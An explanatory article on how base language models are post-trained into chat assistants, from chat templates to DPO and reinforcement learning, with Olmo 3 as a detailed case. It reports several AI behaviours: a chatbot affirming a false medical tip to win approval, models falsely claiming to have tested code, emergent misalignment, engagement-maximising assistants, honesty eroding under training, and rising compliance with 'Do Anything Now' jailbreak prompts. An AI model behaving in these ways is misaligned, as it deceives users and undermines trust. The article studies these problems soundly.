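# How base language models become chat assistants, and why some are tuned for engagement rather than truth

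## What a base model is and what turns it into a chat assistant

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The first and longest phase of training produces a base model, which has no fixed name or manner and may or may not answer a question. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by placing the user's words inside a scripted layout and by training the model further, a phase known as post-training. The resulting instruct model still produces text one small piece at a time, as the base model did, but it assigns different probabilities to the possible continuations.

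### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program picks one, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A paragraph takes perhaps a hundred rounds of this.

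In pretraining, the developer runs the model over real documents and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, lists books, news articles, code and web-forum conversations among those documents. It also points out that a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked multiplication problem, and some understanding of the people arguing to continue a forum argument.

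A base model treats a question as the beginning of a document, and its continuation depends on what kind of document that seems to be. "What is the capital of France?" could be the first line of a quiz. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, uses this example to show that a base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a tuned model answers that the capital is Paris. The question could also be the title of a forum thread, so a username, a date and a joke reply would be reasonable continuations too.

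*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, with InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a list did in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. It continued a nonsense question about eating socks after meditation with a mock question-and-answer page. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to make a point, though they did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. A base model can therefore answer a question, but an answer is only one of several plausible continuations, and how often it gives one depends on the wording of the prompt.

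GPT-3 is also an old model, and some newer base models have already been trained on instruction data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. After the main pretraining run, the developers add a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, which deliberately includes instruction data and worked reasoning to prepare the models for post-training. A base model trained this way has already been trained on many requests followed by replies, so one would expect it to answer plain questions more readily than GPT-3 did. Some developers now cater to researchers who want the older kind of base model. Arcee AI released an ordinary base version of its Trinity Large model, trained on 17 trillion tokens, and a checkpoint from 10 trillion tokens into the same run. According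 to its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the early checkpoint predates any instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

### The conversation as the model receives it

Like a base model, an instruct model continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. A chat application therefore has to turn the conversation into one sequence, using a rule called a chat template. The template labels each message with a role and separates the messages with special tokens that the model's developers reserve for this purpose.

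Suppose a company runs a chatbot with the instruction "Answer in one sentence", and a user asks it for the capital of France. In the widely used layout that the RLHF Book explains, the model receives one continuous string. The string contains the word "system" and the company's instruction, then the word "user" and the question, with markers opening and closing each of these two messages. It ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant".

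The model starts generating where the string ends, which is where an assistant's message should begin, so the most likely continuation is the text of such a message: "The capital of France is Paris." The model then generates the closing marker, and the software detects it and stops generation. Otherwise, the model could go on to write the user's next question too. When the real user writes again, the software adds the new message to the string and submits the whole string to the model again.

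The word "assistant" at the end cues the model to reply. Without it, Hugging Face warns, a model may continue the user's message instead. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

The first message in the string, labelled "system", holds the system prompt. The developer or operator writes it, and the user normally never sees it. It may give the date, set a tone or correct some unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's Harmony format for its open-weight gpt-oss models instead reserves the system message for things like the model's identity and the current date, and puts what most people mean by a system prompt into a separate "developer" message (OpenAI, 2025). Harmony also has separate channels for the model's reasoning and its final answer.

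The system prompt and template together form the chat scaffolding, which is everything around the user's words that is not in the weights. Scaffolding alone can make a base model act somewhat like an assistant. If it receives a transcript of a helpful assistant, with ordinary words as speaker labels, it will often continue with more helpful replies. But its training included few or no examples of the special tokens, and nothing keeps it in the same character from one conversation to the next.

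### Example replies, preferences and reinforcement learning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to a large number of requests inside the chat template. People write these answers, or nowadays often other models do. The training is still next-token prediction, but normally only the reply counts towards the training signal, so the model learns to write the assistant's part rather than the user's. The change comes quickly. In an exercise in the RLHF Book, a small base model with about one billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

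An example shows the model one acceptable reply, but not which of two decent replies is better, so developers also use comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank outputs from their models, then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. During reinforcement learning, the language model wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more probable. Contractors didn't read these replies, so the language model was learning to produce what the reward model predicted they would prefer.

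Developers now arrange these parts differently. Ettinger and colleagues tune Olmo 3 directly on pairs of better and worse replies, with no separate reward model at that stage. They then apply reinforcement learning, checking the results of tasks such as mathematics and code to determine the reward. They also trained a variant with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, so the earlier stages are customary but not necessary. The source of the reward affects the model's behavior a good deal, because a program that checks sums rewards correct answers, while raters reward whatever they like.

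OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that post-training adds little that is new. It describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. Yet the contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. Post-training has grown since then, and took about 9 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. Marks and colleagues nonetheless hold a similar view of present-day assistants. They argue that pretraining produces a model that can write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this picture is.

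### Approval, engagement and truth

A reward based on human judgment raises the question of what people are rewarding. A user who has read that coughing hard can stop a heart attack might ask a chatbot whether to pass the tip on to his father. The chatbot replies that it is a great idea, and that the trick works and could save his father's life. Pleased, the user clicks the thumbs-up and closes the app. The reply is false, but it does well on approval, the user's verdict on what he has just read. It does badly on engagement, meaning how much people use the product, because the conversation ended after one exchange.

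If the chatbot instead says that coughing does not work and that the user's father should call an ambulance, the reply is true, but the user may like it less. Engagement hardly changes. To raise it, the chatbot could end by offering to go through the warning signs that most people miss, which would lengthen the conversation just as much after the true answer as after the false one.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for, and that it wants to measure long-term usefulness and "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". The company also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and treats their return as a sign of usefulness. But rate of return is still a measure of engagement, and people return to products for reasons other than usefulness. Ouyang and colleagues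 noted in 2022 that a business building on a model might want it to keep users on its platform as long as possible, which the users might not want.

Training a model to give answers people approve of can also make it more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, after training largely on what contractors preferred. But contractors can reward the truth only where they recognise it, and they also reward answers that merely seem to show good judgment. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

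Training on human approval does not corrupt an otherwise honest base model, because next-token prediction does not reward truth either. It rewards probable text, and some false answers are probable because people often write them. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these "imitative falsehoods". Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 models of several sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest gave a true but useless answer about mirrors and glass, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Across the model families they tested, the largest models were generally the least truthful. They wrote many of their questions specifically to catch the largest GPT-3, so the scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. The models are also long out of date, but the mechanism the paper describes does not depend on which questions or models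 were tested.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a well-trained base model should still produce some errors even if every sentence in its training data were true. The proof relies on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn what a birthday looks like from thousands of examples, but it can learn an obscure person's birthday only from text that mentions that person. If there is hardly any such text, the model can't tell the right date from the other 364, so it produces a plausible one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

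### Three ways to remove the assistant

People who want to see the "raw" model can mean quite different things by it, since the assistant comes partly from the scaffolding and partly from the weights. There are three things one can take away:

- The system prompt. The operator's instructions go, while the template and the trained weights stay. The simplest conversation in OpenAI's Harmony guide has no system message at all, only a user who asks for 2 + 2 and the opening of an assistant message, and the model still answers 4.
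- The chat template. The same trained weights now receive the user's words as plain text, with no roles and no markers. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" this way. Post-training has still altered the weights, however, so some of the assistant can persist.
- The post-trained weights. Here the researcher goes back to the base checkpoint, which undoes post-training itself.

Many comparisons of base models with assistants change two of these at once. They give the base model plain text and the instruct model its template, so any difference in the output could come from either change. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026), a study of how models talk about themselves, separates the two by also running the instruct model on plain text, for eight pairs of base and instruct models. Comparing these plain-text outputs with the same model's output under its template shows the effect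 of the template, and comparing them with the base model's output shows the effect of the change in weights.

A base model run inside the chat template does not always produce readable text. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts because, according to the paper, the special tokens mean nothing to the model before post-training. Yet *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran every base model inside the template of its instruct version and could still measure how firmly it held to an answer, in models of up to 72 billion parameters. A model can more easily show a preference between answers than write a coherent reply, which may explain part of the difference.

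Often there is no choice. Some developers publish an instruct model but not the base model; Ettinger and colleagues mention Qwen 3 32B as one such case. With commercial services like ChatGPT, the provider applies the template on its own servers, and customers who build on the model can usually change only the system prompt. The provider may also have placed its own instructions above theirs.

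## Making an assistant with a written prompt alone

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a written prompt alone can turn a base model into an assistant (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). They put one long prompt in front of base models, now long obsolete, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Nobody had trained these models as assistants, so whatever they did as assistants came from pretraining and the prompt.

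### Fourteen invented conversations

Two of the researchers wrote the prompt ad hoc, before the team had any tests to optimise it for. It is about 4,600 words long and is online as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens by describing an AI that tries to be helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", then gives fourteen made-up conversations. In one, a user doubts that salting spaghetti water matters, and the assistant suggests cooking two pots and tasting both. In another, a user asks about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh. The assistant says its memory is hazy and recommends looking it up. When the user insists, it gives its best recollection and asks him to double-check.

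The real user's message comes after all this, labeled "Human:", and the model continues with the assistant's reply. When the model writes "Human:" itself, the software treats the reply as finished.

Askell and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, or "HHH". Helpful meant making a clear attempt at the task, honest meant accurate and open about uncertainty, and harmless meant, among other things, politely refusing to help with dangerous acts. The assistant never refuses anything in the prompt's fourteen conversations, but the prompted models still often avoided harmful behaviour, which the researchers attributed to the "personality" the prompt had given them.

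To measure the effect, the team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply the model favoured. Because the replies differed a lot in length, the team compared how much more probable each reply became once the model had seen the question, log[P(reply | question) / P(reply)], rather than raw probabilities. The prompt raised accuracy, and it helped large models more than small ones. It also made the smaller models worse at writing code, apparently by confusing them, but improved the two largest.

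Some of the other results are weaker than they look. Toxicity fell with the prompt, most of all in large models, but some of the drop must come from how the request was worded. The plain models received only the beginning of a sentence, while the prompted ones received a user's request to complete the sentence with "something non-toxic". Contractors also compared models in about 6,000 head-to-head tests, but none included an unprompted model, because it was unlikely to keep to the dialogue format. The tests therefore can't show how much better the prompt was than no prompt. They do suggest that most of the prompt was unnecessary, since a version with a single example conversation won 47% of its contests against the full prompt in the largest model and 44% in the next largest.

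The models did best on the honesty questions, which the researchers found "a bit ironic", since the same models made things up in conversation. The team's own coding tests show how this can happen. The researchers wrote the beginning of the assistant's reply themselves, and had it assure the user that it had tested the function and knew it was correct, though it hadn't tested anything. Askell and colleagues worried that a model could imitate an honest person's manner in this way while falsely implying, for example, that it can book a flight.

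### Training the prompt into the weights

The models could handle 8,192 tokens, and the prompt left only about 1,500 of them for conversation. Fine-tuning a model on the prompt's text would free that space, but it doesn't have the same effect as keeping the text in the prompt. Suppose the text is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. With this list in its prompt, a model will continue with 64. If it is fine-tuned on the list instead, it learns that documents tend to begin 1, 2, 3, so it still doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

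The researchers instead used a method they called context distillation, which trains the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. The quantity to minimise is

L = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model being trained. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is zero when they match.

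The team placed the prompt before many passages of text, half of them ordinary pretraining data and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model over these passages and saved the probabilities of its 50 most likely next tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size, without the prompt, to reproduce the saved probabilities. The small models had been too weak to make good use of the prompt themselves, but this training taught them how the largest model responded to it.

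On many of the tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones, though contractors preferred the prompted ones about 53% of the time. Distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt shrank considerably when the fine-tuned model also had two example conversations in its context. Context distillation is already a form of post-training because it changes the weights, but it uses no human-written example answers beyond those in the prompt, and no human preferences.

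### Three examples against a tuned model

Two years later, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used only three examples. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and responsible assistant, then gives three requests with answers in ChatGPT's style: an engaging opening, usually a numbered list, and a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and the answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and makes constructive suggestions.

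GPT-4 graded the replies to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the safety of replies to 200 harmful ones. The base version of Llama-2-7b, a model from Meta, averaged 2.90 with a bare template, 3.18 with a few plainly written examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Its tuned version averaged 4.47. Better base models scored higher with URIAL than their tuned versions did, by 4.63 to 4.44 for Mistral-7b and by 4.74 to 4.67 for Llama-2-70b.

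The jump from plain examples to URIAL suggests that much of the gain came from style. OpenAI's models graded answers that imitated their own style, which probably raised the scores, although human judges agreed with the models on 87.8% of direct comparisons. There was also some evidence of a gain in substance. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the prompted Mistral base model correctly gave the new name, while the tuned version answered that the name had not changed.

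Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had arrived at this prompt by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They generated answers with the tuned Llama-2-7b, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 examples, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly words like "However", "sorry" and "Remember", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. The researchers concluded that tuning mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

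These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because at every position the base model is given the text the tuned model has already written. Once that text begins "I'm sorry, but", a base model will predict most of the refusal that follows, even if on its own it would have given the instructions the user asked for. A few tokens near the start can determine the rest of the answer. The figures are good evidence that a base model can continue in the assistant's style, but weak evidence that tuning changes little of importance.

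In a later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that URIAL fell short of tuning on MT-Bench, an established test of instruction following. The gap was larger for more capable base models, the opposite of what the 2023 results had suggested. Adding carefully chosen examples narrowed the gap, and the settings for picking tokens also mattered a great deal.

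*RIDE* (2025) also restyled the examples, and again got a base model to beat its tuned version, on three datasets. But the models were Mistral-7B and its first instruct version, from 2023, which had only supervised fine-tuning and is easy to beat by current standards. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites earlier evidence that examples in the prompt work more reliably in larger models, while small ones can benefit substantially from tuning.

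*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) compared base and instruct models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on detecting illicit promotion, with 32 worked examples in each prompt. The instruct version did better in all three families and kept more closely to the required answer format. This is one narrow task, but it suggests that more examples don't simply make up for missing training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had themselves said that coding, mathematics and agent work may still require tuning. None of these studies tested the base versions of the leading commercial models. Some newer base models have already seen instruction data, so a good result with one of them would be weaker evidence of what prompting alone can do than the same result was in 2021.

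### The assistant as a character

A model can refuse requests even when its prompt contains no refusals, if it infers what kind of character is speaking and continues as that character would. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) asks what this character was supposed to be. When developers first asked base models to predict a helpful AI assistant, the training data contained no such assistant. According to a summary in *Jan's shortform*, a page of forum notes, the essay argues that prompts and HHH training constrained the character only lightly. The rest of the character came later, from text about AI systems that entered the training data of the next models.

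The HHH prompt contains a good deal about the assistant's manners but hardly anything about what the assistant is, what it remembers or what it wants, so a model must fill in these details from outside the prompt.

Marks and colleagues give an example of this filling. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments often have this goal, and it is hard to imagine post-training rewarding it. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better or worse, respectively. This is stronger evidence than the paperclip example because the experimenters changed the pretraining data and observed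 the effect on behaviour.

Assistants also show traces of human characters. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why people crave sugar, it refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short introduction to the theory, even says that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like.

On this theory, every training example is evidence about the assistant's character. Training on a reply shifts the model towards the sort of character who would give that reply to that request. This would explain a strange result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to put security holes into code that users had asked for in good faith, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the requests openly asked for insecure code. Someone who inserts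 security holes unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does so on request is just following instructions. If the model only picked up a coding habit, it would be hard to explain why the wording of the request matters so much.

### Whether later training only selects

The strongest reason for doubt is reinforcement learning. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum essay, accepts that supervised fine-tuning works roughly by choosing among characters, since the model sees examples of how the desired character talks, but questions whether reinforcement learning does the same. Reinforcement learning rewards any output that scores well, even if no character in the pretraining data would have written it. Networks that start from random weights, and so have no characters to select from, can learn superhuman chess this way.

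In the discussion under the essay by Marks and colleagues, one commenter argued that large amounts of such training would distort the existing character rather than replace it. The commenter cited *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which an assistant keeps describing itself as honest while training gradually changes what it counts as honest, until honesty no longer gets in the way of finishing tasks. Someone defending the theory conceded in reply that behaviour such as seeking power or gaming tests could come from a character or from something else in the model, and that there is no good evidence yet to tell which.

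Marks and colleagues report signs that post-training adds something to the base model. Researchers have found internal features specific to tuned models, often related to behaviors such as refusal, though in one setting these made up less than 1% of all features. Small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to have acquired new abilities, but in another study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes.

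They also ran their own experiment, in which a user says a coin flip will decide between two tasks and the model continues the user's message. When heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and tails meant one it dislikes, it continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Its base model showed no such preference, typically giving each about half. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected how the model continued the user's message. This rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which tuning only settles who the assistant is and the model remains a neutral predictor.

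They consider the possibility that a model rewarded for keeping users talking might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's interest. None of the characters would need to want to keep the user talking. The drive to do so would lie in how the model switches between them, so studying the assistant's personality would not reveal it.

How much this matters depends on how post-training develops. Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to leave more room for things that are not characters, but they did not find that the theory worked any worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports the impression that newer assistants have less coherent personalities even as they become more capable. Another commenter on the 2026 essay brought up GPT-4o,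 an OpenAI model that some users became strongly attached to. The commenter suspected that some of its "parasitic" conversations had no precedent in the pretraining text, and that it had learned to maximise engagement during post-training. This would be a good counterexample if it were established, but novels and forums contain many flatterers and manipulators, and it is impossible to tell from the conversations alone whether training selected one of them or made something new.

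## Making an assistant by training: an open recipe from start to finish

Training data can sometimes reveal where an assistant's habits came from, which its conversations rarely do, but most developers keep that data secret. Olmo 3 is an exception. In November 2025, Ettinger and colleagues published the models along with their training data, including the example replies, preference pairs and reinforcement-learning tasks. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry also lists the base model's data as released and documented. Olmo 3 is now a year old and much weaker than the leading models, but it is one of the few assistants whose training outsiders can follow from start to finish.

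The family includes Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which is meant for ordinary chat. The Instruct model with 7 billion parameters went through four rounds of post-training:

| Round | Data | Amount | What training makes more probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, with reasoning | Requests with written-out reasoning and an answer | 2.27 million examples (45.4 billion tokens) | The example reply |
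| Supervised fine-tuning, without reasoning | Requests with a direct answer | 2.15 million examples (3.4 billion tokens) | The example reply |
| Preference optimisation | Requests with a better and a worse reply | 260,000 pairs | The better reply, relative to the worse one |
| Reinforcement learning | Requests with a way of scoring replies | 172,000 requests | Whichever of the model's own replies score well |

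This order goes back to InstructGPT in 2022, for which contractors wrote the example replies and ranked the outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on an earlier Allen Institute recipe, describes training on example replies and then on preferences as the standard recipe of early post-training, and counts InstructGPT among its pioneers. Olmo 3 is trained in the same order, but other language models now do most of the work contractors did.

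### Learning from example replies

About 300,000 of the requests in the second round come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They could easily include a question like "My sourdough came out flat. What did I do wrong?"

In the first round, the reply to a chat request like this comes from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It might think for several paragraphs about yeast and water before it answers. In the second round there is only an answer. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so OpenAI's model probably gives the baking advice here. The software then puts the request and the reply into the chat template, and training minimises

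L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of the whole conversation, including the markers, and p is the probability that the model being trained gives to token xₜ, given all the tokens before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 if it belongs to the user's message or the system prompt. Σₜ sums over all positions. A reply token to which the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6, so the least probable tokens have the largest effect. The words about the flat sourdough add nothing to the loss directly, but the model still uses them to predict the reply.

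Chat is only part of the data. Logic puzzles and other reasoning tasks make up about 22% of the second round, and examples of using tools such as web search make up about 11%. Teaching a trial version to reason aloud and then training it to stop raised its average score on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. The resulting model gave short answers with no trace of the reasoning.

The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, hardly changed, going from 66.9 for the base model to 67.1 after both rounds of training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from about 40 to 65, even though the base model had four worked examples in its prompt and the tuned model had none. The test conditions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the MATH result fits poorly with the idea that example replies teach only style, at least when there are 49 billion tokens of them and many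 contain worked mathematics.

### From a preference to a score

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs some way to turn "this reply is better than that one" into numbers. Reward models normally use the Bradley–Terry model, which also serves to rank players from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The request is x, the two replies are A and B, and r is the score that the reward model gives a reply. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If y⁺ is the reply that the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected, training the reward model means minimising

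L = − log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also doesn't include the rater's reasons, so if raters choose the longer sourdough reply because it looks thorough, the reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores.

The next step is to train the language model towards high scores without letting it drift too far from where it started. It should maximise

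E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y | x) )

E is the average over requests x and the model's own replies y. As before, p is the model being trained and p₀ is the model at the start of this stage. KL, the same divergence as in context distillation, measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because a reward model is trained on only certain kinds of reply and can be badly wrong about others. Without it, training may lead the model to strange replies that happen to get high scores.

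This problem has an exact solution:

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the ideal result is the starting model with its replies reweighted. If a friendly reply scores one point more than a curt one, training multiplies the odds of the friendly reply over the curt one by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A reply that the starting model could never write stays impossible at any β. In this idealised form, preference training only selects among replies the model could already produce, which fits the theory of the assistant as a selected character. But with a factor as large as 22,000, training can select a reply the starting model would almost never have written.

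### Doing without the reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses this solution to skip a step. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a reply is thus β times the logarithm of how much likelier the reply has become since the start, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the request. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the two replies answer the same request, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

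L = − log σ( β log[ p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Training reduces this loss by increasing the ratio of the chosen reply's probability to the rejected one's. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues set β to 5 and divide each logarithm by the number of tokens in the reply, so that long replies don't count for more just because of their length.

Only the contrast between the two replies matters, so the chosen one need not be very good. This let the developers take, for many requests, one reply from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, and label the larger model's reply as better. Nobody checks the two answers about the sourdough, so if the small model is right and the large one is wrong, the large model's answer is still labelled as better.

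In a trial with a version of Olmo 3 Think, further supervised fine-tuning on the large model's replies lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, apparently because the model had already learned from better examples. Using the same replies for DPO instead, paired with the weak ones, raised the score to 72.9.

For the Instruct model, the developers added pairs of replies that GPT-4.1 had judged. Their first attempt used replies from a newer set of mostly strong models and did no better than their old data, probably because the replies were all too good to differ much. They then made sure that two of the four replies to each request came from weak models, and used the worst of the four as the rejected reply. A trial model averaged 51.9 before training on these pairs. The judged pairs alone raised its average to 57.4, pairs from large and small Qwen models raised it to 57.6, and both kinds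 together raised it to 60.4.

### Scoring the model's own replies

In the last stage, Olmo 3 writes its own answers to the sourdough question, eight of them. What happens next depends on the kind of request:

- For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 or 0.
- For code, a program runs the reply against test cases.
- For exact instructions, such as a required format, small programs check every condition, and the reply scores 1 only if it meets them all.
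- For general chat, Qwen3 32B reads the reply and gives it a score from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer to compare it with.

Qwen3 judges the sourdough replies. The published judging criteria include helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and the right level of detail, so truth is one consideration among several. About 50,000 of the 172,000 requests are general chat.

The training signal for reply i is its advantage,

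Aᵢ = r(x, yᵢ) − the average of r(x, y) over the eight replies

If Qwen3 gives four of the replies a score of 0.8 and the other four 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the first four each have an advantage of 0.1 and the others −0.1. Training makes the tokens in the first four replies more probable and the tokens in the others less probable. If all eight replies get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the software discards them.

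Ettinger and colleagues left out the KL penalty at this stage, as other developers now often do. They write that this allows larger changes and did not make training unstable or lead the model to exploit the scoring. A clipping rule still removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than about a quarter in one update, but nothing in the objective penalizes the finished model for differing from the starting model. The reweighting formula therefore doesn't describe this stage. The starting model still has some influence, because training can reward only replies that the model writes.

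The choice of rewards also affects how the model replies in chat. When the developers rewarded only exact instruction-following, the model got better at it but worse at AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a judge model compares chat replies. Training on a mixture that included judged chat replies avoided this trade-off. Ettinger and colleagues also extended the larger Think model's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. Its score on IFBench, a harder test of exact instruction-following, rose by about 20 points, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 5.

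### What each stage changed

The developers' own tests of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model show that the changes are uneven. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | After example replies | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
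| Little-known facts (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Chat replies, as judged by GPT-4.1 (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests in "Do Anything Now" prompts | 90.0 | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| Answering harmless requests that resemble attacks | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Preference training doubled Olmo 3's AlpacaEval score. In the trials, the Qwen pairs, which were made without a judge, raised the score almost as much as the judged pairs did. This suggests that Olmo 3 did not just learn to match GPT-4.1's judgments, even though GPT-4.1 wrote many of the example replies, judged many of the pairs and also judges AlpacaEval. GPT-4.1 seems to rate replies higher when they have whatever distinguishes a large model's replies from a small one's.

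The last two rows of the table show that after preference training and reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 was less likely to refuse harmless requests. It was also less likely to refuse harmful requests in "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to play a character without rules. The average over all the developers' safety tests fell only slightly, from 89.5 to 87.6, because the model improved on some of the other tests.

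In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described how the interpretability company Goodfire had traced a loss of this kind to its source. Goodfire found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, for instance when they were part of a story. Part of the change came from training pairs in which the preferred reply went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. A rule that always prefers the larger model's reply will produce such a pair whenever the larger model complies and the smaller one refuses.

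Goodfire also found that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. No developer would have thought to test for this behavior. Preference data can change an assistant's character in ways that nobody chose, and finding out why requires published preference pairs.

### Where the personality comes in

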